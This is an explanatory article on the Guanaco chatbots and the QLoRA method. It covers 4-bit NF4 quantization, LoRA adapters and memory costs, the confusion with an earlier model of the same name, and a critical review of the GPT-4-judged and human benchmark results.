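# Guanaco and QLoRA: fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter language model on one GPU

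## What is Guanaco, and which model does the name mean?

Guanaco is a family of four chatbots that researchers at the University of Washington released in May 2023. Tim Dettmers, Artidoro Pagnoni, Ari Holtzman and Luke Zettlemoyer trained them to show what their new method, QLoRA, could do. The models have roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), usually written as 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B. Each starts from a LLaMA model of the same size, which Meta had released a few months before. An unrelated developer had already given the name Guanaco to a different LLaMA chatbot, and the two are still easy to confuse.

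The Washington models drew attention for two claims that Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) made in *QLoRA*. They reported that they had fine-tuned the 65B model in 24 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 48 GB of memory. Ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of that model takes more than 780 GB. They also reported that the fine-tuned model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on 80 test questions, as graded by OpenAI's GPT-4. The 33B model reached 97.8% and took less than 12 hours to fine-tune on a consumer GPU.

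"ChatGPT" here means GPT-3.5-turbo, not the stronger GPT-4, as The Decoder's *Guanaco is a ChatGPT competitor trained on a single GPU* made clear at the time. According to *Guanaco Models Based on LLaMA*, the team's model card on Hugging Face (a site where developers host models and datasets), the answers came from the March 2023 versions of the commercial systems.

QLoRA saves memory by keeping LLaMA's own weights frozen in 4-bit form and training only small added matrices, called adapters. The abstract that reports the score also warns that chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, selected *QLoRA* for an oral presentation later that year.

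### LLaMA and its first descendants

Meta trained LLaMA on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. A model trained only in this way is called a base model. It can continue a document, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions, as many web pages do. Developers address this with instruction fine-tuning, in which they continue the training on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers until the model answers what it is asked.

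Training a base model was far beyond most university budgets. Once Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, an academic group could start from that, and the problem became finding examples to fine-tune it on.

To make Alpaca, Stanford researchers had an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family write about 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then trained LLaMA to imitate them. This is usually called distillation. *Alpaca vs. Guanaco*, by the software vendor Sapling, dates the release to March 13, 2023, calls Alpaca the first of many such LLaMA models, and says the compute cost only $600.

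Vicuna followed at the end of March. Its developers tuned all the weights of LLaMA 13B on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to a site called ShareGPT. Dettmers and colleagues count this as distillation too, since OpenAI's model wrote the assistant's half of each exchange. The 80 questions used to produce the 99.3% figure also come from the Vicuna project.

Open Assistant took a slower route, with volunteers writing both sides of the conversations and ranking one another's replies. LAION, the group behind the project, made the whole dataset free for anyone to use. The first release is called OASST1. The project also trained its own 33B LLaMA chatbot on this data.

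### How the Washington team made its Guanaco

The QLoRA team trained more than 1,000 models, and for LLaMA it tried eight instruction datasets, including Alpaca's and OASST1. It released 32 sets of adapters, one for each dataset at each of the four model sizes. Only the four trained on OASST1 are called Guanaco. They were the best chatbots in the team's own tests.

OASST1 holds 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Each conversation is a tree in which a user message may have several replies, and each reply may have several follow-ups. The volunteers ranked the alternatives. A language model trains on a single sequence of text, so the team reduced each tree to one path by keeping only the top-ranked reply at every level.

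That left 9,846 examples according to the conference version of *QLORA*, by Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, or 9,209 according to the preprint. The larger figure is very probably right, because the file Dettmers published, *openassistant-guanaco*, has about 9,850 training rows and another 518 for testing. All other training settings are the same in both versions.

Those settings make for a small training run. At every model size the team ran 1,875 steps, with 16 conversations in each step and at most 512 tokens per conversation:

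1,875 × 16 = 30,000 sequences

30,000 ÷ 9,846 ≈ 3.05 passes through the data

The models went through the dataset about three times (3.3 times if the preprint's count is right). Each run covered at most 15.4 million tokens, including repeats. The 65B model took 24 hours to train for 1,875 steps, or about 46 seconds a step. The 512-token limit is somewhat under 400 English words, which is fairly tight for a conversation with several turns.

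Guanaco's training was entirely supervised. At each position in a conversation, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the adapters to make the actual next token more likely. OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked replies for use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers typically train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that this second model scores highly. Open Assistant's own 33B chatbot went through RLHF. Dettmers and colleagues left it out for every dataset so that differences between their models would reflect the data and not the training objective. They therefore used the volunteers' rankings only to select the replies Guanaco would learn to imitate, and did not train it on the rejected ones.

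The team trained Guanaco on whole conversations from OASST1, so the model also learned to predict what users write. This choice has less evidence behind it than others in the recipe. For datasets with a clear split between instruction and response, the team trained on the responses alone. In a side experiment with the 7B model on four other datasets, Dettmers and colleagues found that training on the responses alone gave slightly better results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (38.6% against 37.5% on average). They did not measure how this affects a chatbot's conversation, which matters more for Guanaco.

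Guanaco also differed from its rivals in its training data, OASST1, whose guidelines forbade contributors to use GPT models. "QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" describes Guanaco as the only top model in its comparison not trained on proprietary data. If that is right, Guanaco learned to chat from text written by people, while Alpaca and Vicuna learned largely from the output of OpenAI's models.

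It is harder to know how strictly the volunteers kept to the rule. In one sample answer that Dettmers and colleagues printed in the preprint, Guanaco responds to a request for the time with an apology that "as an AI language model" it has no real-time information. That was a stock ChatGPT phrase. A volunteer might have typed it to imitate how assistants were then expected to sound, or pasted it in, and LLaMA may have learned it from web text before any fine-tuning. This is a reason to treat "no GPT text" as a rule of the project rather than a verified property of the data.

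The team published only the adapters. To run Guanaco, a user loads the matching LLaMA model and adds the adapters, so Meta's licence still applies. The code is in a separate repository, UW NLP's *QLoRA*, which includes scripts that repeat the training at each size.

### The other Guanaco

A developer who publishes as JosephusCheung had released another model named Guanaco before the QLoRA preprint came out on May 23, 2023. Featherless, a company that hosts models, dates that release to April 8 in its listing, *JosephusCheung/Guanaco* (2023). CausalLM's project page gives an earlier date, March 16, three days after Alpaca came out.

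This Guanaco is a single 7B model, also built on LLaMA. JosephusCheung started with Alpaca's 52,000 examples and added 534,530 more in English, Chinese, Japanese and German, some of them distilled from OpenAI models. The Chinese entries cover simplified characters and the traditional forms used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The full dataset has about 586,000 entries, roughly sixty times the number of conversations in the Washington team's dataset, though an entry and a conversation are not equivalent units.

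The aims also differed. JosephusCheung wanted a multilingual model that could role-play and keep track of a long conversation. The model also labels its refusals, using one label for legal, ethical or safety reasons and another for sexual content. JosephusCheung warns in the Hugging Face model card that the model has no filter against harmful, biased or explicit output.

JosephusCheung also used the card to accuse the newer QLoRA project of trying to "piggyback on the reputation of Guanaco" and to dispute the quality of its method. These are one party's claims, and Dettmers and colleagues appear never to have answered them in public. Their paper cites Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and Open Assistant but not JosephusCheung's model.

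The dates support JosephusCheung's claim to have used the name first, but they are little evidence of motive. Developers routinely gave LLaMA's descendants animal names, and the Merck Veterinary Manual describes the guanaco and the vicuña as the wild counterparts of the llama and the alpaca. With the other three names in use, guanaco was the obvious one left. Two developers could easily have chosen it independently, though a team that knew of the earlier model might still have cited it as a courtesy. Experiments can, however, test the complaint about quality.

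| | University of Washington's Guanaco | JosephusCheung's Guanaco |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Dettmers, Pagnoni, Holtzman, Zettlemoyer | JosephusCheung |
| Release | May 2023 | Spring 2023, before the Washington models |
| Sizes | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | 7B |
| Training data | 9,846 conversations from OASST1 | Alpaca's 52,000 examples plus 534,530 entries |
| Form | Adapters for LLaMA | Complete model weights |
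| Licence | Apache 2.0 for the adapters, MIT for the code; LLaMA's licence also applies | GPL-3.0 |
| Dataset name | timdettmers/openassistant-guanaco | JosephusCheung/GuanacoDataset |

Language is a poor guide to which Guanaco model a page is about. OASST1 is multilingual too, so the Washington models also respond in several languages, though less well outside English, according to the team's model card on Hugging Face.

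"Guanaco 33B" does not always mean a Washington model either. Hugging Face's *Guanaco SuperCOT* is a 33B community model, but its description has the same 534,530 extra entries as JosephusCheung's. The software company Accubits confused the Washington models with JosephusCheung's in *InstructEval Models Explained, Guanaco*. It gives the Washington models' four sizes and their OASST1 training, then describes JosephusCheung's dataset for grammar analysis and "cross-lingual self-awareness".

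An author's name, when there is one, shows which Guanaco is meant. For example, a developer who converted the largest Washington model for use on ordinary computers titled the page *Tim Dettmers' Guanaco 65B GGML*. If no author is named, the dataset name is the safest thing to look for. The files also help, because JosephusCheung's *Guanaco* is a complete model with seven weight files totaling about 27 GB, while the Washington release has only adapters. The Washington models take input as turns labeled "Human" and "Assistant", while JosephusCheung's format extends Alpaca's and puts the earlier conversation in the instruction field. A user who mixes up the formats is likely to get worse answers from either model.

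The Washington dataset, openassistant-guanaco, still has its own following on Hugging Face, where an undated listing shows 6,700 downloads and 440 likes. Dettmers last changed the file on May 27, 2023. Another user's copy on the site gives the same count of 9,846 samples and lists the Apache 2.0 licence. It is unclear how much of this traffic comes from fine-tuning tutorials, because a download count does not separate learners from researchers or automated tests.

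## How does QLoRA fit a 65B model on one GPU, and what does it cost in quality?

Fine-tuning a model in the ordinary way takes much more memory than running it. For every parameter, the GPU must hold the weight itself, a gradient (how much a small change in that weight would change the error) and the optimizer's own records. The team used the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages per parameter. With 16-bit weights and gradients and 32-bit averages, the bill is:

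2 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 12 bytes per parameter

12 × 65 billion = 780 GB

Dettmers and colleagues don't itemize their figure of "more than 780 GB", but this standard breakdown reproduces it. Storing each layer's intermediate results takes additional memory. A developer would need at least seventeen 48 GB cards.

### What freezing the weights saves

LoRA, which dates from 2021, avoids most of this bill. A layer in a language model multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a second, much smaller path beside it:

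Y = XW + sXL₁L₂

If W has h rows and o columns, L₁ has h rows and r columns, and L₂ has r rows and o columns. The number r is called the rank, and s is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. At r = 64, the rank the team used for Guanaco, L₁ and L₂ for that matrix together hold 524,288, or about 3% as many. One of the two usually starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins.

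Training updates only L₁ and L₂, so the GPU needs gradients and optimizer records only for them. This removes most of the 10 bytes, out of 12 per parameter, that gradients and optimizer records would take in full fine-tuning. The frozen weights still take 2 bytes each, or 130 GB for the 65B model, and now account for most of the memory.

For a 7B model, Dettmers and colleagues found that the adapters took 26 MB, while the base model took 5,048 MB even after they had cut it to 4 bits. The gradients that flow between layers took 567 MB, or 18 MB per sequence with gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed. Shrinking the adapters would therefore save almost no memory, so the saving had to come from the base model's weights, W. The team could also put adapters on every layer without using much more memory.

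### Storing a weight in 4 bits

A 4-bit number can take 16 values, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels. The levels must cover the full range of the weights, so one very large weight can widen the range so much that most of the others are rounded to just a few levels. QLoRA splits each matrix into blocks of 64 weights so that a large weight affects only its own block. It divides the weights in each block by the largest absolute value among them, so they all fall between −1 and 1, and stores that value as the block's constant.

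NF4 is the set of levels. Trained weights roughly follow a normal distribution, with many values near zero and few far from it. Dettmers and colleagues therefore took the levels from the quantiles of a normal distribution (the points that cut it into equally likely slices) and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. Rounded, they are:

−1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1

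The gaps between levels are about 0.08 near zero and almost 0.3 at the ends. The team wanted one of the 16 levels to be exactly zero, which left 15 to split into 8 positive and 7 negative.

Suppose a weight of 0.03 sits in a block whose largest absolute value is 0.08:

0.03 ÷ 0.08 = 0.375

nearest level: 0.338

0.338 × 0.08 ≈ 0.027

The restored weight is 10% too small. Nearly every weight has an error like this, but some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel when a layer adds up thousands of products.

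The weights are only approximately normally distributed. When the team tested the weights feeding each unit of LLaMA 7B, 7.5% of the units failed a normality test that perfectly normal data would fail 5% of the time. Across models from four families, NF4 had the lowest average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) at 27.41, compared with 29.48 for the better of two ordinary 4-bit floating-point formats and 34.34 for 4-bit integers.

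### The last few gigabytes

Storing one 32-bit quantization constant for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. Double quantization reduces this overhead by storing each constant in 8 bits and keeping one 32-bit constant for every 256 of them.

before: 32/64 = 0.5 bits per parameter

after: 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) ≈ 0.127 bits per parameter

Double quantization saves about 3 GB of memory on the 65B model. This saving matters on a single 48 GB GPU because the reported total is 45.0 GB, and without double quantization it would be about 48 GB.

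Paged optimizers handle the brief memory spikes that long sequences can cause, which would otherwise crash the run. QLoRA uses a feature of Nvidia's software to put the optimizer's records in memory that the GPU shares with the CPU. When the GPU runs out of room, the records move to ordinary CPU memory, and they return when the optimizer needs them for an update.

Paged optimizers are the least documented of QLoRA's three additions. The team found no loss of speed at 65B with a batch size of 16, but it published no detailed measurements because memory spikes were rare. It also did not establish when paging would slow training down.

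| Model | Full 16-bit fine-tuning, at 12 bytes per parameter | 16-bit weights alone | QLoRA, reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 84 GB | 14 GB | 6.9 GB |
| 13B | 156 GB | 26 GB | 11.3 GB |
| 33B | 396 GB | 66 GB | 24.7 GB |
| 65B | 780 GB | 130 GB | 45.0 GB |

The 33B model needs just over the 24 GB of memory on a large consumer card, so it fits only with paging. The QLoRA totals are for one sequence of 512 tokens at a time. Longer sequences or larger batches take more memory, although a developer can process a batch in pieces and add up the gradients before each update.

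QLoRA uses the 4-bit form only for storage. Each time a layer runs, the software makes a temporary 16-bit copy of W by looking up the stored levels and multiplying them by their constants. It expands the weights again in the backward pass, because the error signal has to pass through W to reach the adapters in earlier layers. It computes weight gradients for L₁ and L₂ but not for W. Because the adapters train against the rounded weights, they can learn to correct for some of the rounding.

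### What 4-bit storage costs

Quality could suffer because the weights are rounded or because only the adapters learn. Comparing QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA isolates the rounding.

Dettmers and colleagues made this comparison by fine-tuning all four sizes of LLaMA on two instruction datasets, Alpaca and FLAN v2, and testing them on MMLU. They report mean scores of 53.0 for 16-bit LoRA, 53.1 for NF4 with double quantization and 52.2 for ordinary 4-bit floats. (The eight NF4 scores they print average 53.0, the same as 16-bit LoRA.) For the same model size and dataset, the NF4 and 16-bit scores differ by up to 1.4 points in either direction, with no trend by size.

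This is good evidence that rounding did little harm to the knowledge already in LLaMA. It is weaker evidence about how well the model learns during fine-tuning, because fine-tuning hardly changes the larger models' MMLU scores. LLaMA 65B scored 63.4 with no tuning, 62.5 after QLoRA training on Alpaca, and 63.9 after FLAN v2. A method that trained the model poorly could still have scored about as well. The 7B model is more informative because FLAN v2 raised its score from 35.1 to about 45. In that case, NF4 scored 1.1 points below 16-bit LoRA.

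Later results are mixed. In *AQLoRA*, Islam (2026) fine-tuned the 1.4B model phi-1.5 and averaged its accuracy over eight commonsense tests. QLoRA scored 74.7% with peak memory of 3.83 GiB, and 16-bit LoRA scored 74.8% with 5.18 GiB.

QLoRA did less well on code generation. Blumenberg, Graave and Fingscheidt (2025), in *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B on programming problems. The untuned model averaged 26.0% on two coding tests, 16-bit LoRA reached 34.2%, and QLoRA with NF4 reached 29.3%, so QLoRA achieved 40% of 16-bit LoRA's improvement.

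One of the two tests has only 164 problems, and the difference there is ten problems. When the same researchers tuned the model to follow instructions, NF4 scored slightly higher than 16-bit LoRA (29.7% against 28.8%), which is hard to explain except as noise. Still, a five-point gap on code is large enough that a developer with a demanding task should measure the loss rather than assume it is zero.

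### Would better levels help?

Dettmers and colleagues called NF4 "information theoretically optimal" for normally distributed weights, reasoning that each of its 16 levels should be used equally often, or 6.25% of the time. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, counted how often each level occurs in LLaMA 13B and found a range of about 2% to 9%.

Part of the reason is that QLoRA divides each weight by the largest in its block before rounding, so the distribution of the values it rounds depends on the block size. A bigger block tends to contain a bigger maximum, which leaves the other values closer to zero. No fixed set of levels can therefore be optimal for every block size. Yoshida calculated that in blocks of 4,096, fewer than 1% of weights would typically land on the top two levels.

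Yoshida also built sets of levels that really were used equally often, and they performed badly. A third design, with levels placed to minimize the average rounding error, beat NF4 fairly consistently in blocks of 4,096 weights. In blocks of 64, the size QLoRA uses, it beat NF4 in only 6 of 10 comparisons, so Yoshida wrote that the objection has no bearing on QLoRA's empirical results.

Blumenberg and colleagues point out that a quantizer should aim to use its levels equally often only when the values are spread evenly. A good quantizer minimizes error, which can mean assigning levels to large weights that seldom occur. They derived levels that minimize the error in the original weights, measured after multiplying the block constant back in.

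They also noticed that NF4 reserves both −1 and 1 for the largest weight in a block, though a block normally needs only one of them. Dividing by the largest weight with its sign included always maps that weight to 1, which frees the level at −1 for another value. On Llama-3.1 8B, this version, called BOF4-S, cut the mean squared error by 12% and perplexity from 8.53 to 8.46.

These gains are real but small. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.2 3B had a perplexity of 10.12 in 16 bits and 10.72 in NF4. The best result with the new levels was 10.64, and that also required keeping a few outlying weights in 16 bits. Most of the loss seems to come from having only 16 levels, regardless of where they are placed. After fine-tuning on code, the same variant scored 32.0% against NF4's 29.3%, though the caution about small tests applies here too.

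Another approach, described in Deng, Zhang and colleagues' *CLoQ* (2025), is to start the adapters at values that cancel as much of the rounding error as possible on a small sample of text. This helps most when the rounding is severe. On arithmetic problems, a 2-bit Llama2-13B prepared this way beat a 4-bit version trained with standard QLoRA.

### What training only the adapters costs

The usual practice in 2023 was to put adapters on two matrices in each of the model's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Dettmers and colleagues could not match full fine-tuning that way when they trained LLaMA 7B on the Alpaca data. They needed adapters on every linear layer, and once they had those, the adapters' rank made no difference. They also tuned the settings of the full fine-tuning baseline, which made it a fairer comparison than Alpaca's defaults.

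The QLoRA team also compared the method with full fine-tuning on T5, an older family of models. The two scored about the same on models of up to 3B parameters. At 11B, full fine-tuning scored 62.0 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, and QLoRA scored 60.9. The 62.0 probably comes from earlier published work, since the team left the row for its own replications blank at that size. LoRA with 16-bit weights scored 60.7, so the gap has more to do with adapters, or with differences in the training setup, than with 4-bit storage.

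The QLoRA team did not run full fine-tuning at 33B or 65B, which they acknowledge in their discussion of limitations. The abstract's claim that QLoRA preserves "full 16-bit finetuning task performance" appears in the same sentence as the 65B model, but for the two largest Guanacos it is an extrapolation from smaller models.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) soon challenged the broader claim that adapters match full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, they trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, with adapters on all layers and no 4-bit storage. They used both raw text of up to 20 billion tokens, as in pretraining, and instruction data, which is closer to how people normally use LoRA.

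On raw code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of test problems after 20 billion tokens. The best adapter, at rank 256, solved 22.4%, which full fine-tuning had nearly reached with a fifth of the data. On instruction data for code, rank mattered a great deal. After four passes through the data, the adapters solved 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning solved 49.7% at best. These results conflict with the QLoRA team's finding that rank is irrelevant, but that finding came from Alpaca, a much easier dataset that may not have tested the limits of low-rank adapters.

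The adapters' one clear advantage was that the model kept more of its old abilities. After instruction training on code, the fully tuned model averaged 41.4% on tests of commonsense and science, while the model with a rank-64 adapter averaged 50.9%. Biderman and colleagues found that even adapters with low ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality when trained on a general mixture of instructions and conversations, which resembles Guanaco's data more than code does.

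*LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, helps explain when adapters are enough. The company's researchers varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at a single rate would put one at a disadvantage.

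LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets when it had adapters on all layers. It did worse when the data contained more information than the adapters could store and, in some settings, when batches were large. In reinforcement learning, where each attempt yields little more than a score, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

Guanaco falls well within the range that favors LoRA. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that training text carries roughly 1 bit of information per token and that a model can store roughly 2 bits per parameter. The Guanaco data had at most 5 million distinct tokens, or about 5 million bits. By the lab's parameter counts, rank-64 adapters on an 8B model have about 175 million parameters, enough to store 350 million bits. The small batches and the use of adapters on every linear layer also favored LoRA. Full fine-tuning on the same conversations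 would probably not have made a noticeably better chatbot, even at 65B, although nobody has tested that directly.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different internal structure. Two models that score the same on one test could therefore still differ on another.

### Speed, and what developers use now

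Dettmers and colleagues wrote that QLoRA uses less memory than full fine-tuning without training more slowly. It is slower than 16-bit LoRA because it has to expand the weights on every pass. Islam cites several studies that put QLoRA's training speed at 0.7 to 0.8 times LoRA's.

LoRA skips the weight gradients for W, and Thinking Machines Lab calculates that it therefore needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. If training time were proportional to arithmetic, QLoRA would lose much of that saving and take roughly 85% to 95% as long as full fine-tuning.

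The adapter can also slow the finished model. Developers can merge a 16-bit adapter into 16-bit weights so that it adds no computation, but merging it into 4-bit weights would mean rounding them again, so they usually keep it separate. *Breaking the Blocks* (2026) timed one attention matrix of Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H800. The matrix took 0.409 milliseconds with NF4 weights alone and 0.987 milliseconds with a QLoRA adapter beside them. The paper promotes a competing method, and timing a single matrix exaggerates the effect on a whole model.

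Developers can recover some of the lost time. Islam kept a fifth of the layers in 16 bits, which made training about 5% faster at the same accuracy. Choosing the layers with the largest rounding errors worked no better than choosing at random. *PLoRA* (2025) describes using the memory that 4-bit weights free up to train several adapters at once. With a 7B model, this gave 4.72 times the throughput of training one QLoRA adapter at a time, which helps developers who want to try many settings but doesn't produce a single model sooner.

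LoRA is still the usual way to fine-tune a model when memory is short. *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning*, a 2026 article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, calls full fine-tuning impractical in many cases because models now have tens of billions of weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide in the documentation for Hugging Face's training library, shows developers how to reproduce the Thinking Machines results. Researchers also continue to modify LoRA. For example, Tastan's *LoFT* changes how the optimizer treats the adapters and reports a much smaller gap to full fine-tuning.

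NF4 remains a standard baseline for 4-bit training. The software company Unsloth distributes 4-bit models that keep selected layers in 16 bits. Newer data-center GPUs support faster methods based on 8-bit numbers. In Islam's comparison on phi-1.5, three successors or variants of QLoRA all scored within about half a point of the original. Plain LoRA is faster and avoids the rounding, so QLoRA is useful when a model does not fit in memory at 16 bits.

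## Did Guanaco match ChatGPT?

Guanaco 65B did about as well as ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) on the 80 questions that Dettmers and colleagues used, but clearly worse on harder questions that other researchers tried a month later. The team honestly reported the 99.3% it measured, but the test did not distinguish well between good chatbots.

### How the team got 99.3%

The 80 questions make up the Vicuna benchmark. For each question, the team showed GPT-4 one answer from ChatGPT and one from Guanaco and asked it to score both out of ten. Guanaco's result is its total score as a percentage of ChatGPT's.

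GPT-4 tends to give a higher score to whichever answer comes first. Dettmers and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders and took the average:

ChatGPT's answer first: 96.7%

Guanaco's answer first: 101.9%

(96.7 + 101.9) ÷ 2 = 99.3%

Swapping the order of the answers moved the result by 5.2 points, while the final gap between Guanaco and ChatGPT was 0.7. Guanaco's score of 99.3% has a 95% confidence interval of 94.9% to 103.7%, which overlaps the intervals for Vicuna 13B (94.9%) and Google's Bard (94.8%). Eighty questions were too few to rank these models clearly.

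A small gap on this scale can also reflect a large difference in quality. GPT-4 scored only 114.5%, but its rating in the team's head-to-head tournament corresponded to about a 90% chance of beating ChatGPT. Dettmers and colleagues suspected that the scale caused the wide intervals, because nobody had defined what 8 out of 10 means across different questions. They recommended having judges choose between two answers instead.

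The preprint's results also contained an error. They gave Open Assistant's 33B chatbot exactly the same figures as Vicuna 13B, including the 94.9% average, apparently because a row was copied. The conference version lowers Open Assistant's average to 78.1%. With that correction, Guanaco 33B, at 97.8%, appears far better than Open Assistant, which is the same size and was trained with RLHF on the same dataset.

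### The tournament

For the head-to-head comparisons, a judge saw two chatbots' answers to the same prompt and picked the better one or declared a tie. The team converted the outcomes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

new rating of A = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The actual score is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Every model started at 1,000, and K, which controls how far one match can move a rating, was 32. The winner of a first match between two new models therefore gained 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points.

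The human raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, with three people judging each pair of answers. Guanaco 65B finished on 1023 and ChatGPT on 916, which gives:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((916 − 1023)/400)) ≈ 0.65

The team also had GPT-4 judge responses to the Vicuna benchmark and the OA benchmark, a set of 953 user messages from the OASST1 validation data. The last two rows below show the results of applying the same formula to each set of ratings.

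| | Human raters, Vicuna benchmark | GPT-4 as judge, Vicuna benchmark | GPT-4 as judge, OA benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1348 | 1294 |
| Guanaco 65B | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| Guanaco 33B | 1009 | 992 | 1002 |
| Vicuna 13B | 984 | 974 | 936 |
| Guanaco 13B | 975 | 913 | 885 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1010 | 879 | 860 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 | 1015 |
| Bard | 909 | 902 | not rated |
| Guanaco 65B's expected win rate against ChatGPT | 65% | 58% | 49% |
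| Guanaco 65B's expected win rate against GPT-4 | 29% | 13% | 16% |

Guanaco 65B's lead over ChatGPT disappears on the OA benchmark, which has about twelve times as many prompts as the Vicuna benchmark. If anything, Guanaco should have had an advantage on OA, since it was trained on other conversations from the same collection, OASST1. The team also checked OASST1 for Vicuna questions and found no overlap.

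The team reported intervals of only ±1 Elo point for the Vicuna tournament judged by GPT-4, calculated by replaying the same matches in 10,000 random orders. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed why reshuffling is necessary by simulating 1,000 matches between two models. When the models were close, a single ordering could put the weaker one ahead. Averaging over at least 100 orderings made the ratings much more stable.

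The QLoRA team went well beyond that number, but reshuffling 80 questions cannot show what would happen with a different 80. As a rough check, if each question is treated as one independent win or loss, a 58% win rate has a 95% interval of about 47% to 69%, which includes an even match. The 65% from human raters has an interval of about 54% to 75%. On the OA benchmark, the interval for 49% is 46% to 52%, or somewhat wider because some messages come from the same conversation.

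Elo also gives each model a single rating, which can hide how it did against a particular opponent. When GPT-4 compared Guanaco 65B with ChatGPT on the Vicuna questions, Guanaco's wins exceeded its losses by 16% of all judgments. Counting ties as half a win, that is a 58% win rate, the same as the ratings imply. Against Bard, the same calculation gives 86%, but the ratings imply only 67%. Boubdir and colleagues found that Elo could reverse the order of two nearly equal models when a much stronger third model was in the pool.

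LMSYS, the research group behind Vicuna, later stopped computing ratings this way for its own public leaderboard. In December 2023, it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits the ratings to all the matches at once, and reported more stable ratings and more precise confidence intervals (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023).

### How reliable were the judges?

Dettmers and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.42 among the human raters, who agreed less when both chatbots were strong. It was only 0.25 between GPT-4 and the human majority. The researchers also compared answers from ChatGPT and Guanaco 65B themselves, and often disagreed about which was better.

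GPT-4 and the humans agreed more about whole systems, with a rank correlation of 0.55. They disagreed most about Guanaco 7B, which the humans ranked third of eight and GPT-4 ranked last. The humans ranked ChatGPT seventh, and their ratings imply that Guanaco 7B would beat it 63% of the time. It is hard to believe that Guanaco 7B was the better assistant, so this casts doubt on the human figure for Guanaco 65B too.

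GPT-4 also rated its own answers much higher than people did, at 1348 against 1176. The QLoRA team treated this as a possible bias. Some of the gap could come from inconsistent human raters, since random votes pull all ratings toward the average. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) also found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than humans did, but they had too little data to establish a bias.

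The evidence for the order effect is much stronger. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to compare Vicuna 13B's and ChatGPT's answers to the same 80 Vicuna questions, in both orders. Vicuna won 51.3% of the time when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second, and GPT-4's verdict changed on 37 of the 80 questions.

When Wang and colleagues compared Vicuna with the much weaker Alpaca 13B, only 4 verdicts changed after they swapped the order of the answers. Order matters most when two answers are close in quality, as Guanaco's and ChatGPT's were.

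Averaging GPT-4's scores over both answer orders, as the QLoRA team did, removes much of its bias toward one position but does not make each judgment accurate. Wang and colleagues labeled all 80 comparisons by hand as a win, tie or loss. GPT-4 with the standard prompt matched their majority verdict 52.7% of the time. Asking it to explain before scoring, sampling several judgments and using both orders raised this to 62.5%. Individual annotators averaged 71.7%, a slightly inflated figure because each one's vote counted toward the majority.

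Length can also bias a model judge. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time. GPT-4, which produced the 99.3% figure, did so only 8.7% of the time, which suggests that crude padding would probably not have misled it.

Zheng and colleagues also provide the main evidence in favor of LLM judges. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Their comparisons included models of very different quality, such as GPT-4 and untuned LLaMA 13B, which probably explains much of the difference from Wang's result. An LLM judge can be good at telling strong chatbots from weak ones but unreliable at judging whether Guanaco matches ChatGPT.

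The QLoRA team did more than it had to about these problems. It ran human comparisons alongside the automated ones and released every model answer with its human and GPT-4 ratings, so anyone can recheck the results. Still, the abstract's description of GPT-4 grading as "a cheap and reasonable alternative to human evaluation" is too favorable, given that the kappa between GPT-4 and the human raters was 0.25.

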